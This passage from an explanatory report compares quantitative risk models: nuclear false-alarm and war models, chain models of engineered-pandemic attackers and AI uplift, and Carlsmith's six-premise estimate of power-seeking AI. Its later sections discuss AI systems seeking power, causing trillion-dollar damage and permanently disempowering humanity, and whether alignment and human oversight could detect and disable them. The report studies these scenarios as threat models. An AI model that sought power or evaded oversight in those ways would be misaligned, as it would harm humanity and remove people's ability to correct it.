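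For steps that have never happened, the model starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then updates on the n occasions when the step could have happened and did not:

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

The average of this distribution is 1/(n + 2). The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett and colleagues (2013) counts the Norwegian rocket as the only test in calm times of whether leaders would launch, so n is 1 and the average probability is one in three. They found no applicable case for a crisis, so n is 0 and the average is one in two.

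They ran the model 10,000 times with random inputs. Since some analysts believe that no leader would act on a warning in calm times, they also ran a version in which a launch can happen only during a crisis. All figures are annual probabilities.

| | Launch possible in calm or crisis | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
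| Median if one country moves its submarines away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Median if both do | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if one country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Median if both do | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The high end of the interval is 350 times the low end in the main version and 5,000 times in the crisis-only version, so the model does little to narrow the estimate.

### What the estimate rests on

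In calm times, the number of alarms has little effect on the estimated risk, because each extra alarm that goes no further is also evidence that officers recognise false ones. Suppose threat conferences occur r times a year and none has led to an attack conference in the 37 years that the model covers. By the formula above, the average chance that the next threat conference leads to an attack conference is 1/(37r + 2), so alarms reach the president about r/(37r + 2) times a year. If leaders launch in one out of three of those cases, the annual risk is 0.85% when r is 1 and 0.89% when r is 4.

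This rough version of the model gives a result close to the full model's estimate of roughly 1% a year for calm periods. It also explains why, as Barrett and colleagues report, the estimated risk would fall proportionally less than the alarm rate if alarms had been rarer throughout the period. A cut in alarms that began today would reduce the risk more, because it would leave the past evidence unchanged.

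The part of the estimate that covers calm periods therefore resembles the survival bound for natural extinction more than a count of failing parts, because it depends mainly on 37 quiet years and one decision in 1995. The formula also assumes that no alarm has ever reached the highest level, although the team treats the Norwegian rocket as roughly such a case. Counting it would about double the figure in this rough version.

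The crisis half of the estimate depends on a judgement about how often crises occur. The model's most likely value is one crisis in 50 years, which counts only the Cuban missile crisis, and its average is about 2.7% a year. If crises contribute about 1% a year to the risk, then, allowing for rounding, between a fifth and just over half of crises would end in a mistaken launch. Readers who think that share is too high have a reason to distrust the total risk estimate.

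### Submarines and alert levels

The model shows more clearly why some measures would help. It gives the chance that officers have not yet explained an alarm when the time to decide runs out as

e^(−w/y)

where w is the time available and y the average time it takes to resolve an alarm. The most likely value of y is 3.5 minutes. If Russia's sensors indicate missiles from the continental United States during a crisis, its leaders have about 16 minutes, and roughly 1% of false alarms would remain unexplained. If the missiles seem to come from a submarine near the coast, the leaders have practically no time and nearly every alarm would remain unexplained. Moving submarines far from the other country's shores would turn the second situation into something like the first.

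In the table, moving submarines reduces the risk more than lowering alerts half the time, whether or not leaders would launch in calm periods. This ranking holds even though the total risk is so uncertain, but it depends on the team's simplifying assumption that alerts would be lowered half the time. Pavel Podvig, the arms control specialist who proposed the lower alerts, wanted forces off alert most of the time. If both countries kept their forces off alert throughout calm periods, only crises would be dangerous and the median would be about 0.3%, the same as if both moved their submarines.

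Either measure might also make a deliberate attack more likely. A country that had promised to keep its submarines away could exploit the other's trust by bringing one close for a surprise attack. A country that learned to detect when its rival was off alert could choose that moment to strike. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where the team worked, wants further analysis of such effects before anyone recommends the measures.

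### A model without a probability

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, extended the tree to every important route they could identify, 14 in all. Six begin with a real threat: a war that a nuclear-armed state fights itself, a proxy war in which it only supports others, or a crisis, each of which can escalate intentionally or by accident. Another four begin with a nuclear explosion that a state mistakes for an act of war, and the last four with a false alarm. The total rate is

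λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

where λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a first strike, λ_F the rate of false beliefs that an attack has begun, and each P the chance that such an event leads to a launch.

An analyst who includes both deliberate attack and mistaken launch in one model can at least set out the trade-off over alert levels. Keeping missiles ready to launch may deter an attack while making a mistaken launch more likely. The safest alert level depends on the relative size of the two risks.

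Baum and colleagues decline to estimate either, writing that doing so now would take "considerable guesswork" and would probably give badly mistaken results. They collected 60 historical incidents, but turning these into probabilities would require judging how close each came to war, and experts disagree about that. For example, by some accounts, a Soviet submarine officer ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis and a colleague stopped him, while other accounts hold that the submarine never came close to firing. Counting incidents would not reliably rank the routes, because the team searched more thoroughly for some kinds of incident than for others and found more American cases.

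Baum and colleagues use an older chain model by the engineer Martin Hellman to show where the difficulty lies. Hellman multiplied the yearly rate of events that could start a crisis (0.06), the chance that one becomes a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis (0.33), the chance that someone then uses a nuclear weapon (0.1 to 0.5) and the chance of escalation to full-scale war (0.1 to 0.5). The result is about 0.02% to 0.5% a year. This 25-fold spread comes entirely from the last two steps, for which there is no record. Baum and colleagues argue that Hellman should also have given ranges for the first two, which rest on just three events. They still value the chain because each step suggests a different way to prevent a war, which is clear even without the numbers.

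### Missing paths, shared causes and thin data

A fault tree includes only the failures that somebody thought of. Barrett and colleagues accept that missing paths may make their total too low, but they also suspect that they overestimated the chances of a crisis and of nuclear terrorism. As with the Reactor Safety Study, nobody can tell whether the total is too high or too low. Barrett and colleagues advise giving less weight to particular values than to ranges and overall trends. A missing path does less harm to a comparison of two measures if neither measure affects that path. But in the invented reactor, the forgotten power supply lay on the same path as the pumps, and omitting it reversed a ranking.

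Political tension is a shared cause of nearly every event in the nuclear trees. As Baum and colleagues point out, it makes threats and some kinds of false alarm more frequent, and makes leaders more willing to act on both. Multiplying averages taken over calm and crisis ignores this connection and can underestimate the risk. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that countries spend 1% of the time in crisis. In calm times, serious false alarms come once a year and 1 in 10,000 leads to a launch. In a crisis, they come ten times as often and 1 in 10 leads to a launch. Multiplying the average alarm rate by the average chance of a launch gives 0.12% a year. The correct figure, found by treating calm and crisis separately, is about 1%.

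Analysts can give a shared cause its own branch if they recognise it, as Barrett and colleagues do with crises, but they cannot do this for causes nobody has noticed. The model also still assumes that the timing of a terrorist attack is independent of whether there is a crisis, although an adversary could choose to attack during one. Governments can also act on the shared cause itself. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016) recommends that the United States consider adjusting its forces to pose less of a threat to Russia's ability to retaliate. Russian leaders who feared a first strike less would have less reason to believe a false alarm.

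More data would help with some steps, but the US military has chosen not to publish its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. The absence of war is also a weak test of the model. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out an annual probability above 8% at the 95% level, and their mean of 2% is well below that limit. At 2% a year, the chance of 37 years without such a war would be 47%, so the record is unsurprising whether the risk is 2% or close to zero. They also note that Hellman put the risk of war from all causes at about 1% a year, close to their median, but they took their crisis probabilities from Hellman's work, so the two estimates are only partly independent.

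### From nuclear war to existential catastrophe

Both nuclear models stop at the outbreak of war. Baum and colleagues do not model its severity, and they acknowledge that a war begun by mistake might involve only one or a few weapons. A large war between the United States and Russia could reduce food production for years, and Barrett and colleagues consider it possible that civilisation would collapse or humanity would die out. An estimate of existential risk therefore also needs, at least, the probability that a launch leads to a large war and the probability that such a war causes an existential catastrophe.

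Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all mistaken launches lead to a large war and that 1 in 100 large wars ends in existential catastrophe. A 2% annual chance of a mistaken launch then implies an existential risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. If the chance that a large war ends in existential catastrophe could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the annual risk ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, before allowing for uncertainty about the chance of a launch.

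These extra steps do not affect the choice between moving submarines and lowering alerts, as long as both prevent the same kinds of war. But they matter a great deal when comparing either measure with the food stockpile from the first section, which would save lives only after a war began and so does not appear in either tree.

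## A chain model of engineered pandemics

The reactor tree and most branches of the nuclear trees describe accidents. A pandemic could also begin with a laboratory accident, but much of the worry about engineered pathogens concerns deliberate release by amateurs working alone, scientists with a grudge or governments with weapons programmes. Amateurs are far more numerous than governments but far less capable, so it is hard to tell which group is the greater danger. The answer matters because a measure that stops one group may do little to stop another.

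In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a chain model that runs from an actor's intention to attack to a biological event. The actor has to complete every step in between.

### Power and the number of steps

In the model, each actor has a certain amount of power, a single number that stands for money, skill, staff and equipment together. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply around a threshold and levels off near 1. A standard formula for such a curve is

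s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the actor's power, m is the power that gives an even chance of passing, and k sets the steepness. If an actor faces N independent steps of equal difficulty, the chance of passing them all is s(x)^N.

Sandberg and Nelson also assume that power follows a power law, a pattern that roughly describes the largest fortunes and the sizes of cities. A few actors have a great deal of power and most have little:

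n(x) = C / x^a

Here n(x) is the number of actors with power x, C sets the overall number, and strong actors are rarer when a is larger. If a is 3, doubling the power cuts the number of actors to one-eighth. The expected number of events caused by actors with power x is n(x) × s(x)^N.

For an example with invented values, let k be 1, m be 5, C be 10,000 and a be 3, and consider only three levels of power. There are then 10,000 weak actors with power 1, 80 middling actors with power 5 and 10 strong actors with power 10. (Ten happens to be the largest number of states known to have run offensive biological weapons programmes at the same time.) A weak actor has a 1.8% chance of passing any one step, a middling actor 50% and a strong actor 99.3%. If everyone tries once, the groups account for these shares of the expected events:

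| Number of steps | 10,000 weak actors | 80 middling actors | 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 17% | 4% |
| 2 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 50% | 49% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 21% | 79% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

Weak actors outnumber strong ones by 1,000 to 1, but a strong actor is about 55 times as likely to pass a single step. Weak actors would therefore account for most successes if only one step were required. A strong actor is about 3,000 times (55 × 55) as likely to pass two steps, which more than offsets the difference in numbers.

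Sandberg and Nelson's first result is that if an event did occur, the culprit would probably be highly powered, even though weaker actors are far more common. The culprit would not necessarily be the most powerful actor, because once an actor can pass nearly every step, extra power adds little to the chance of success, while the number of actors keeps falling. If power varied continuously in the five-step example, the most likely culprit would have a power of about 7.4, which gives a 92% chance of passing each step.

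The calculation has to treat each level of power separately because an actor's power is a shared cause of success at every step, much as political tension is a shared cause of the events in the nuclear trees. The average chance of passing one step, across all 10,090 actors, is about 2.3%. Raising this average to the fifth power and multiplying by the number of actors gives about 0.00006 expected events. The correct total is about 12, nearly 200,000 times higher.

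### Which measures the results favour

When an attack requires many separate steps, the model suggests focusing on the few actors who could complete them all, which favours arms control and intelligence on state programmes and other well-funded groups.

Second, weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones in the number of events they cause as the number of steps falls. This could happen if a product or service let customers skip several steps. Making every step easier would have a similar effect. If weak actors' chance of passing each step rose from 1.8% to 25%, they would cause about as many events as strong actors even with five steps. Measures that reach many people, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and putting safeguards on AI models, then become more valuable. Sandberg and Nelson stress the importance of keeping the steps difficult and hard to bypass.

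The third result is that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step is the main limit on what an actor can do. For example, an actor with power 5 who faces four easy steps (m = 1) and one hard step (m = 8) has a 98% chance of passing each easy step and a 4.7% chance of passing the hard one. The chance of passing all five is 4.4%, almost the same as for the hard step alone.

This is consistent with the equal leverage of steps in a chain, because some chances are much harder to halve than others. Raising m by 1 at the hard step, where the actor has no spare power, cuts the chance of passing it by 62%. The same increase at an easy step, where the actor has more power than needed, cuts the chance by only 3%.

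The same reasoning applies to new technology. Lowering m by 1 at the hard step would make success about two and a half times as likely, while lowering it at an easy step would make almost no difference. Someone assessing a new tool should therefore ask whether it helps with the hardest step before counting how many steps it helps with. The model does not include the cost of changing m.

### Why there is no total

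These results do not depend on the total number of actors. If C were a thousand times smaller, every group would shrink by the same factor and the shares in the table would stay the same. Researchers can therefore use the model to compare types of attacker without estimating the total risk.

To calculate the total, an analyst would have to estimate how many people would try, how often, and how likely each would be to succeed. As with the nuclear models, the analyst would also need to add the later steps that lead to an existential catastrophe, because the chain ends at a biological event.

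Those extra steps could also change the ranking of attackers. A strong actor might be able to cause a worse outbreak than a weak one, but a government might have more reason than a lone extremist to avoid releasing a disease that could spread to its own population. Governments also may not be the strongest actors, since most past state programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon.

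GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates annual deaths from bioterrorism by combining six parameters, with help from a forecasting survey. Six experts and five superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, reviewed the model. Such an estimate lets readers compare bioterrorism with other causes of death, which Sandberg and Nelson's model does not, but it needs a defensible value for every parameter.

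### One very hard step

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepts the idea of a chain and argues that one step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the rest. He concludes that only a highly resourced actor deliberately trying to cause harm could produce an agent with very severe consequences. He considers it damaging to control large numbers of people's access to biotechnology, and would put less emphasis on that and more on intelligence gathering, since a programme of the necessary size would leave a large footprint.

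Montague presents this as a challenge to Sandberg and Nelson. He says they argued that weak actors as a class make up most of the danger, and noted that one exceptionally hard step might invalidate their conclusion. The main finding in the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More* is the reverse, that the likely culprit is a powerful actor. The abstract adds that weak actors overtake powerful ones only when there are fewer steps. Montague's description fits that qualification but not the main finding, so his own conclusion is much closer to theirs than he suggests.

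A single very hard step has much the same effect as many moderate ones. In the one-step version of the invented example, raising m from 5 to 10 increases the strong actors' share of expected events from 4% to 74%. The total also falls steeply, because even a strong actor now has only a 50% chance of success.

Still, Montague's argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges that he built a model because empirical data were lacking. His figures describe how much harder the step is, but the chain model needs the probability that a given actor would pass it. This matters because he says weak actors are unable to produce such an agent, but even a very small chance for each of them might add up. In the example, weak actors are the larger danger unless each is less than a thousandth as likely to succeed as a strong actor.

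*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It attributes the rarity of past bioterrorism mostly to technological limits, and most future risk to the many people and groups who would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. It recommends DNA synthesis screening, better safeguards on AI models that can assist with biology, and more government spending on intelligence and disruption.

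Both authors therefore want more intelligence work, though Montague would look for large programmes and the essay focuses on poorly resourced attackers. They disagree about access controls because they disagree about whether new technology can remove the main obstacle. Montague argues that neither AI nor recent advances in biotechnology make the hardest step easier, and that attempts to skip it either move the effort elsewhere or fail. If he is wrong, the case for access controls is much stronger. Evidence about this step would do more to settle the dispute than a better estimate of the total risk.

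### Attackers who adapt

An earlier model, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 Biological Threat Risk Assessment, used an event tree to assess attacks with 28 biological agents. Its main product was a ranking of those agents by risk. The central objection to the model was that attackers, unlike reactor pumps, can observe a defence and change their plans.

The National Research Council reviewed the model in 2008. The department had asked experts to estimate the probability that terrorists would make each choice and had entered the answers as fixed inputs. The council considered this a fundamental mistake. Terrorists try to exploit weaknesses in a defence, so the probability that they will choose a particular course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

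In a simple example, attackers can use route A, which succeeds 10% of the time, or route B, which succeeds 8% of the time. Experts expect them to choose A in 70% of attempts. In a model with fixed choices, that share stays at 70% whatever the defender does, while adaptive attackers always take the route more likely to succeed.

| Defensive measure | Fall in successful attacks if choices are fixed | Fall if attackers adapt |
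|---|---|---|
| Halve the success rate of route A | 37% | 20% |
| Halve the success rate of route B | 13% | 0% |
| Halve both | 50% | 50% |

If attackers' choices are fixed, an analyst can judge the two measures separately and add their effects. If attackers adapt, protecting B has no benefit on its own, but adding it to the protection of A raises the benefit from 20% to 50%. An analyst who used the fixed model might fund only the protection of A and expect nearly twice the benefit it would bring.

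The council proposed three kinds of model that would do better. The first calculates the attacker's best decision. The second has three stages: the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then limits the damage using what the investment provided. The third uses game theory, which studies choices that depend on what others are expected to do.

The review also found mathematical and statistical errors and a lot of needless detail. The department had asked its experts for probability distributions over the probabilities in the tree, although the average of each distribution would have given the same results. Its model of how disease spreads required data that do not exist. It had published only relative risks, so nobody could see the underlying probabilities and consequences. The council thought decision-makers needed some sense of the size of the absolute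 risks, though it did not ask for precise figures. It unanimously advised against using the model for decisions until the department had corrected these faults.

The model held the attackers' choices fixed, so its ranking could be out of date as soon as the government acted on it. If the government stockpiled a treatment for the top-ranked agent, terrorists would have a reason to choose another.

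Ezell, Bennett and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010) that no single method is likely to be enough to assess terrorism risk, and that event trees remain useful alongside models of the attacker's decisions. Probabilities are a normal way to express a defender's uncertainty about what a terrorist will choose, even if the terrorist is not choosing at random. Game theory also has weaknesses, because it requires assumptions about what attackers want, what they know and how well they reason.

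An analyst could combine the two sides' methods by using a model of the attacker's decisions to produce the probabilities for an event tree. To meet the council's objection, she would have to recalculate those probabilities for every defence under consideration. The results would still be only as good as her understanding of the attackers, but she would no longer be assuming that they ignore the defences.

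The objection applies only partly to Sandberg and Nelson's chain. In a pure chain, attackers cannot substitute one step for another, so making any step harder always helps. But they may look for a route that has fewer steps or avoids the hardest one. Sandberg and Nelson's second result describes what would happen if such a route existed, but their model takes the number of steps as given and cannot estimate how likely attackers are to find one.

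### What a trial of one parameter can add

Much of the recent concern is that AI could make the steps easier for people with little training. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 participants. Among those with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without access.

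These percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, too few to show whether AI helped or hindered. By a standard approximation, the completion rate with AI could be from about 0.2 to 2.8 times the rate without it. Using the larger amount of data from individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

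The top of the range for a single task is about 3.5 times the bottom, and this uncertainty compounds over a chain of tasks. If the same uplift applied at each of five steps, the central estimate would make overall success 5.4 times as likely. The low end would cut it to about a fifth, and the high end would raise it about 120-fold. So even with data from a randomised trial, the top of the range for the whole chain is more than 500 times the bottom.

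Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. The next table applies the trial's estimates to the weak actors in the invented example, assuming that AI gives the other two groups no help:

| Uplift for weak actors at every step | Their share of events with two steps | Their share with five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 1 (no effect) | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 1.4 | 18% | under 0.1% |
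| 2.62 | 43% | under 0.1% |

With two steps, weak actors could cause a small share of events or the largest share, so a more precise trial of uplift might change where a government should concentrate its effort. Their share is negligible across the whole range of uplift estimates when there are five steps, and more precision wouldn't change the ranking. The analyst would do better to find out first whether attackers can skip steps.

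This calculation assumes the same uplift at every step, but in Sandberg and Nelson's third result the hardest step matters most. An average uplift over several tasks could hide a large effect on that step, or it could come mostly from help with easier ones.

The trial also tested only novices using AI models from mid-2025. It therefore provides little evidence about how much AI would help a trained scientist or a state programme, and newer models may help more. Trials of this kind are expensive, and *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that they may not reflect the most likely attackers or the facilities available to them. They also measure proxies for the ability to carry out an attack, because testing the whole process would be highly unethical.

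### Forecasts with and without safeguards

No large-scale AI-enabled biological attack has happened, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives this as the reason informed people still disagree about how worried to be. One way to estimate the total risk without a record of attacks is to ask people directly, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a survey of biosecurity specialists, biologists and superforecasters.

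The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. This estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell back to 0.4% if governments also required screening of DNA orders and AI companies put stronger safeguards on their models.

On these figures, the safeguards would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI added. This proportion would be the same if all three forecasts were ten times too high, so a general tendency to exaggerate or understate the danger affects it less than the total. It is still a judgement about how well the safeguards would work, and it could be wrong if attackers found ways around them. The forecast also covers both measures together, so it does not show which one a government should fund first.

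The forecasts are also about a much smaller disaster than an existential catastrophe. Screening and AI safeguards mainly obstruct people who rely on commercial suppliers and public AI models, and a state programme might need neither. If only a powerful actor could cause the worst pandemics, measures that prevent most epidemics that kill 100,000 people could leave much of the existential risk in place.

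## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe and its rivals

In the biological models, AI is a tool that people might use to cause harm. Another worry is that AI systems will take control from humans. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a chain model of this danger that later analysts criticised, adapted and recalculated.

### The six premises

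In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) starts from the idea that a capable system that plans ahead will usually have a reason to gain power, because power helps it achieve its objectives. He breaks the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

1. People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy (65%).
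2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
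6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. When he entered his lowest and highest plausible figures for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10%. His note gives no new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell which of them he had changed his mind about.

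The original estimate is now more than five years old, and the first two premises look more likely than they did. Carlsmith's main doubt about the second premise, on incentives, was that planning and strategic awareness might be less useful than they seem. That doubt is weaker now that AI companies sell agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The first premise is harder to judge because it also requires systems to beat the best humans at tasks that bring power.

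If both premises were certain and the other four figures stayed the same, the total would be 9.9%. But the other figures might change. Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety, and an early arrival would leave less time.

### Where the reviewers differ

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects twelve sets of answers, some of them added later. The overall estimates range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, and *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers.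 The table compares these medians with Carlsmith's own figures and those of four reviewers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Super-forecasters | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Anonymous engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 25% | 77% | 10% | 90% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 58% | 40% | 75% | 30% | 80% |
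| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 65% | 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 20% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% | 98% | none given | 70% |
| Product of the steps | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 44% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 65% | 2% | 2% |

The products of Leopold Aschenbrenner's and Daniel Kokotajlo's six probabilities differ by a factor of 84. They disagree most about premise 5, by a factor of 4.75. Aschenbrenner thinks people could correct failures fairly easily with the help of cybersecurity, control over computing power and other AI systems, while Kokotajlo expects institutions to respond badly. The next largest gap is over feasibility, a factor of about three, and they nearly agree about incentives.

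This suggests which questions Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo should discuss first, but agreeing on one of them would not bring their totals close together. If Aschenbrenner adopted Kokotajlo's figure for premise 5, his total would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%, and Kokotajlo's would still be nearly 18 times as high.

Comparing estimates step by step can also show disagreements that don't appear in the totals. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the risk at about 2%. Wallace thinks the systems probably won't be feasible by 2070. The engineer thinks they almost certainly will be, but expects early warnings to lead people to prevent the worst failures. If both became certain of feasibility (premise 1) and changed nothing else, Wallace's total would rise to 17%, while the engineer's would rise only to 2.5%. Progress in AI should therefore alarm Wallace far more than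 the engineer, who should worry more if people ignored the early warnings.

Some of the gaps may come from the wording. Carlsmith admits that his premises are imprecise and that two people may interpret them differently. He also regards premise 6, where he and the superforecasters are far apart, as largely a question of ethics, which more evidence about AI would do little to settle.

### Combining the experts

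*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) describes an interactive model of the six premises, built by the project Modelling Transformative AI Risk. It runs in Analytica, a program that draws each quantity as a box and each influence as an arrow. Users set their own six probabilities with sliders, compare their result with the reviewers' and decide how much weight to give each person. They can also give weight to "outside views", arguments from comparable cases such as what happens to one species when a more intelligent one appears. The program combines all of these into a single estimate.

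The combined estimate depends heavily on how the program averages the experts' answers. The article gives a median of 9.15% among the reviewers, but the median of their twelve stated totals is just under 3%, probably because the program multiplies the median answers for each premise. Doing this for the ten reviewers who gave plain figures for at least five of the premises produces about 10%.

The medians give a higher result because most of the sceptics strongly doubt only one or two premises, and they doubt different ones. Wallace's 10% for feasibility and the engineer's 10% for trillion-dollar damage keep their own totals low but have little effect on the medians for those premises. The mean of the twelve totals is higher still, at about 17%, because a few very high answers dominate it. The three methods give results that differ by a factor of about six. The program can also replace each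 probability with a range, which lowers the median result but barely changes the mean.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* lists estimating the value of policies among the benefits of such models. Its main diagram has sections for the six premises, for the outside views and for combining them, but none for policies. To test a policy, a user has to decide which premise it would affect and by how much, and move that premise's slider. If a policy cut the chance of trillion-dollar damage by a quarter, it would cut the product of each reviewer's six probabilities by a quarter. But reviewers may not agree that the policy would achieve that much. The engineer already expects people to respond to early warnings, so he might think much of what the policy requires would happen anyway.

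The project's members hope that a shared model will help opponents cooperate. They cite a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. Agreeing on a plan may also be a more realistic goal for AI than agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

### Does a longer chain give a lower answer?

In Carlsmith's chain, humanity is safe if any one of the six premises is false. Critics object that this treats survival as the default and makes the estimate too low. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the estimate. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can reach at most 53% with six steps, or 28% with twelve. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

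Multiplying the steps' probabilities is valid if the catastrophe requires every step and each probability correctly assumes the earlier steps. Splitting a step in two then leaves the answer unchanged. Forecasters make mistakes when they fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. For example, if AI systems had already caused $1 trillion of damage, governments and companies would probably have ignored earlier warnings, so a forecaster should be more pessimistic about whether they would stop the problem from growing.

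Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, calls the 5% estimate "much too low". He finds it more natural to list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. He merged some of Carlsmith's premises and gave three probabilities, 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. However, the number of steps explains little of the disagreement, because Carlsmith's own three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%.

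Carlsmith accepts that a many-step argument can bias the answer, but replies that a short argument can create the opposite bias by hiding how many things have to happen. He adds that a bias in one method does not make another method better, and that some outcomes do have many requirements. He also restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got the same result. This is weak evidence, since he already had a total in mind and, as he admits, was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

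The reviewers' estimates are a slightly better test. Ben Garfinkel, whose answers multiply to 0.4%, wrote in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he would have predicted a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' overall estimate was about five times the product of their medians, though multiplying medians from different people may explain some of that gap.

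The direct estimate is higher in all three cases, as the critics would expect. But it could equally be the mistaken one, because a vivid outcome can seem more likely than the steps it depends on.

Carlsmith treats the product of the six probabilities as a lower bound because some catastrophes could bypass one of the steps. His examples include systems that people deploy by accident or build out of scientific curiosity. Leaving out these cases can also mislead anyone who uses the product to rank interventions. A policy that weakened commercial incentives enough to halve the probability of premise 2 would halve the product, but it would do little about those other cases.

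### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* (2025) starts from the ways humanity could survive. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on their work, sets out the four they consider:

- Technical plateau (T): scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau (C): humanity bans the research that would make it so.
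- Alignment (A): extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight (O): people can reliably detect and disable systems that do have destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of doom is

P(D) = P(not T) × P(not C, given not T) × P(not A, given neither T nor C) × P(not O, given none of the others)

If each way of surviving has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. This illustrative figure is not comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, which is the chance that humanity permanently loses power by 2070.

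The formula has the same form as Carlsmith's, since each failed way of surviving is a step towards catastrophe. The two lists differ mainly in what they include. A ban on research is one of the four ways to survive, but it has no step of its own in Carlsmith's chain, where it would act mainly by making premise 4 less likely. In the survival model, raising the chance of a successful ban from 50% to 75% halves the risk to about 3.1%, as would the same improvement in alignment. Giving up on a ban doubles the risk to 12.5%. An analyst using this model would compare campaigning for a ban directly with research on alignment and oversight. With Carlsmith's list, she would more naturally compare ways of making systems safe with ways of responding when they fail, and might never consider a ban.

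Grossi objects to assigning even odds out of ignorance, because the four ways of surviving are connected. If the best way to oversee powerful AI is to use aligned AI systems, then a failure of alignment leaves only the other methods of oversight. He therefore cuts the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 25%, which raises the risk from 6.25% to about 9.4%. Allowing for a similar connection between oversight and a ban raises it to 10.4%.

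The direction of this adjustment is easier to defend than its size. Grossi assumes that aligned AI would always make oversight work, so that kind of oversight should be as likely as alignment, at 50%, but his calculation implies 25%. He acknowledges that the principle behind the even odds, which gives equal probability to possibilities one cannot tell apart, is controversial. Dividing oversight into different categories would give a different answer.

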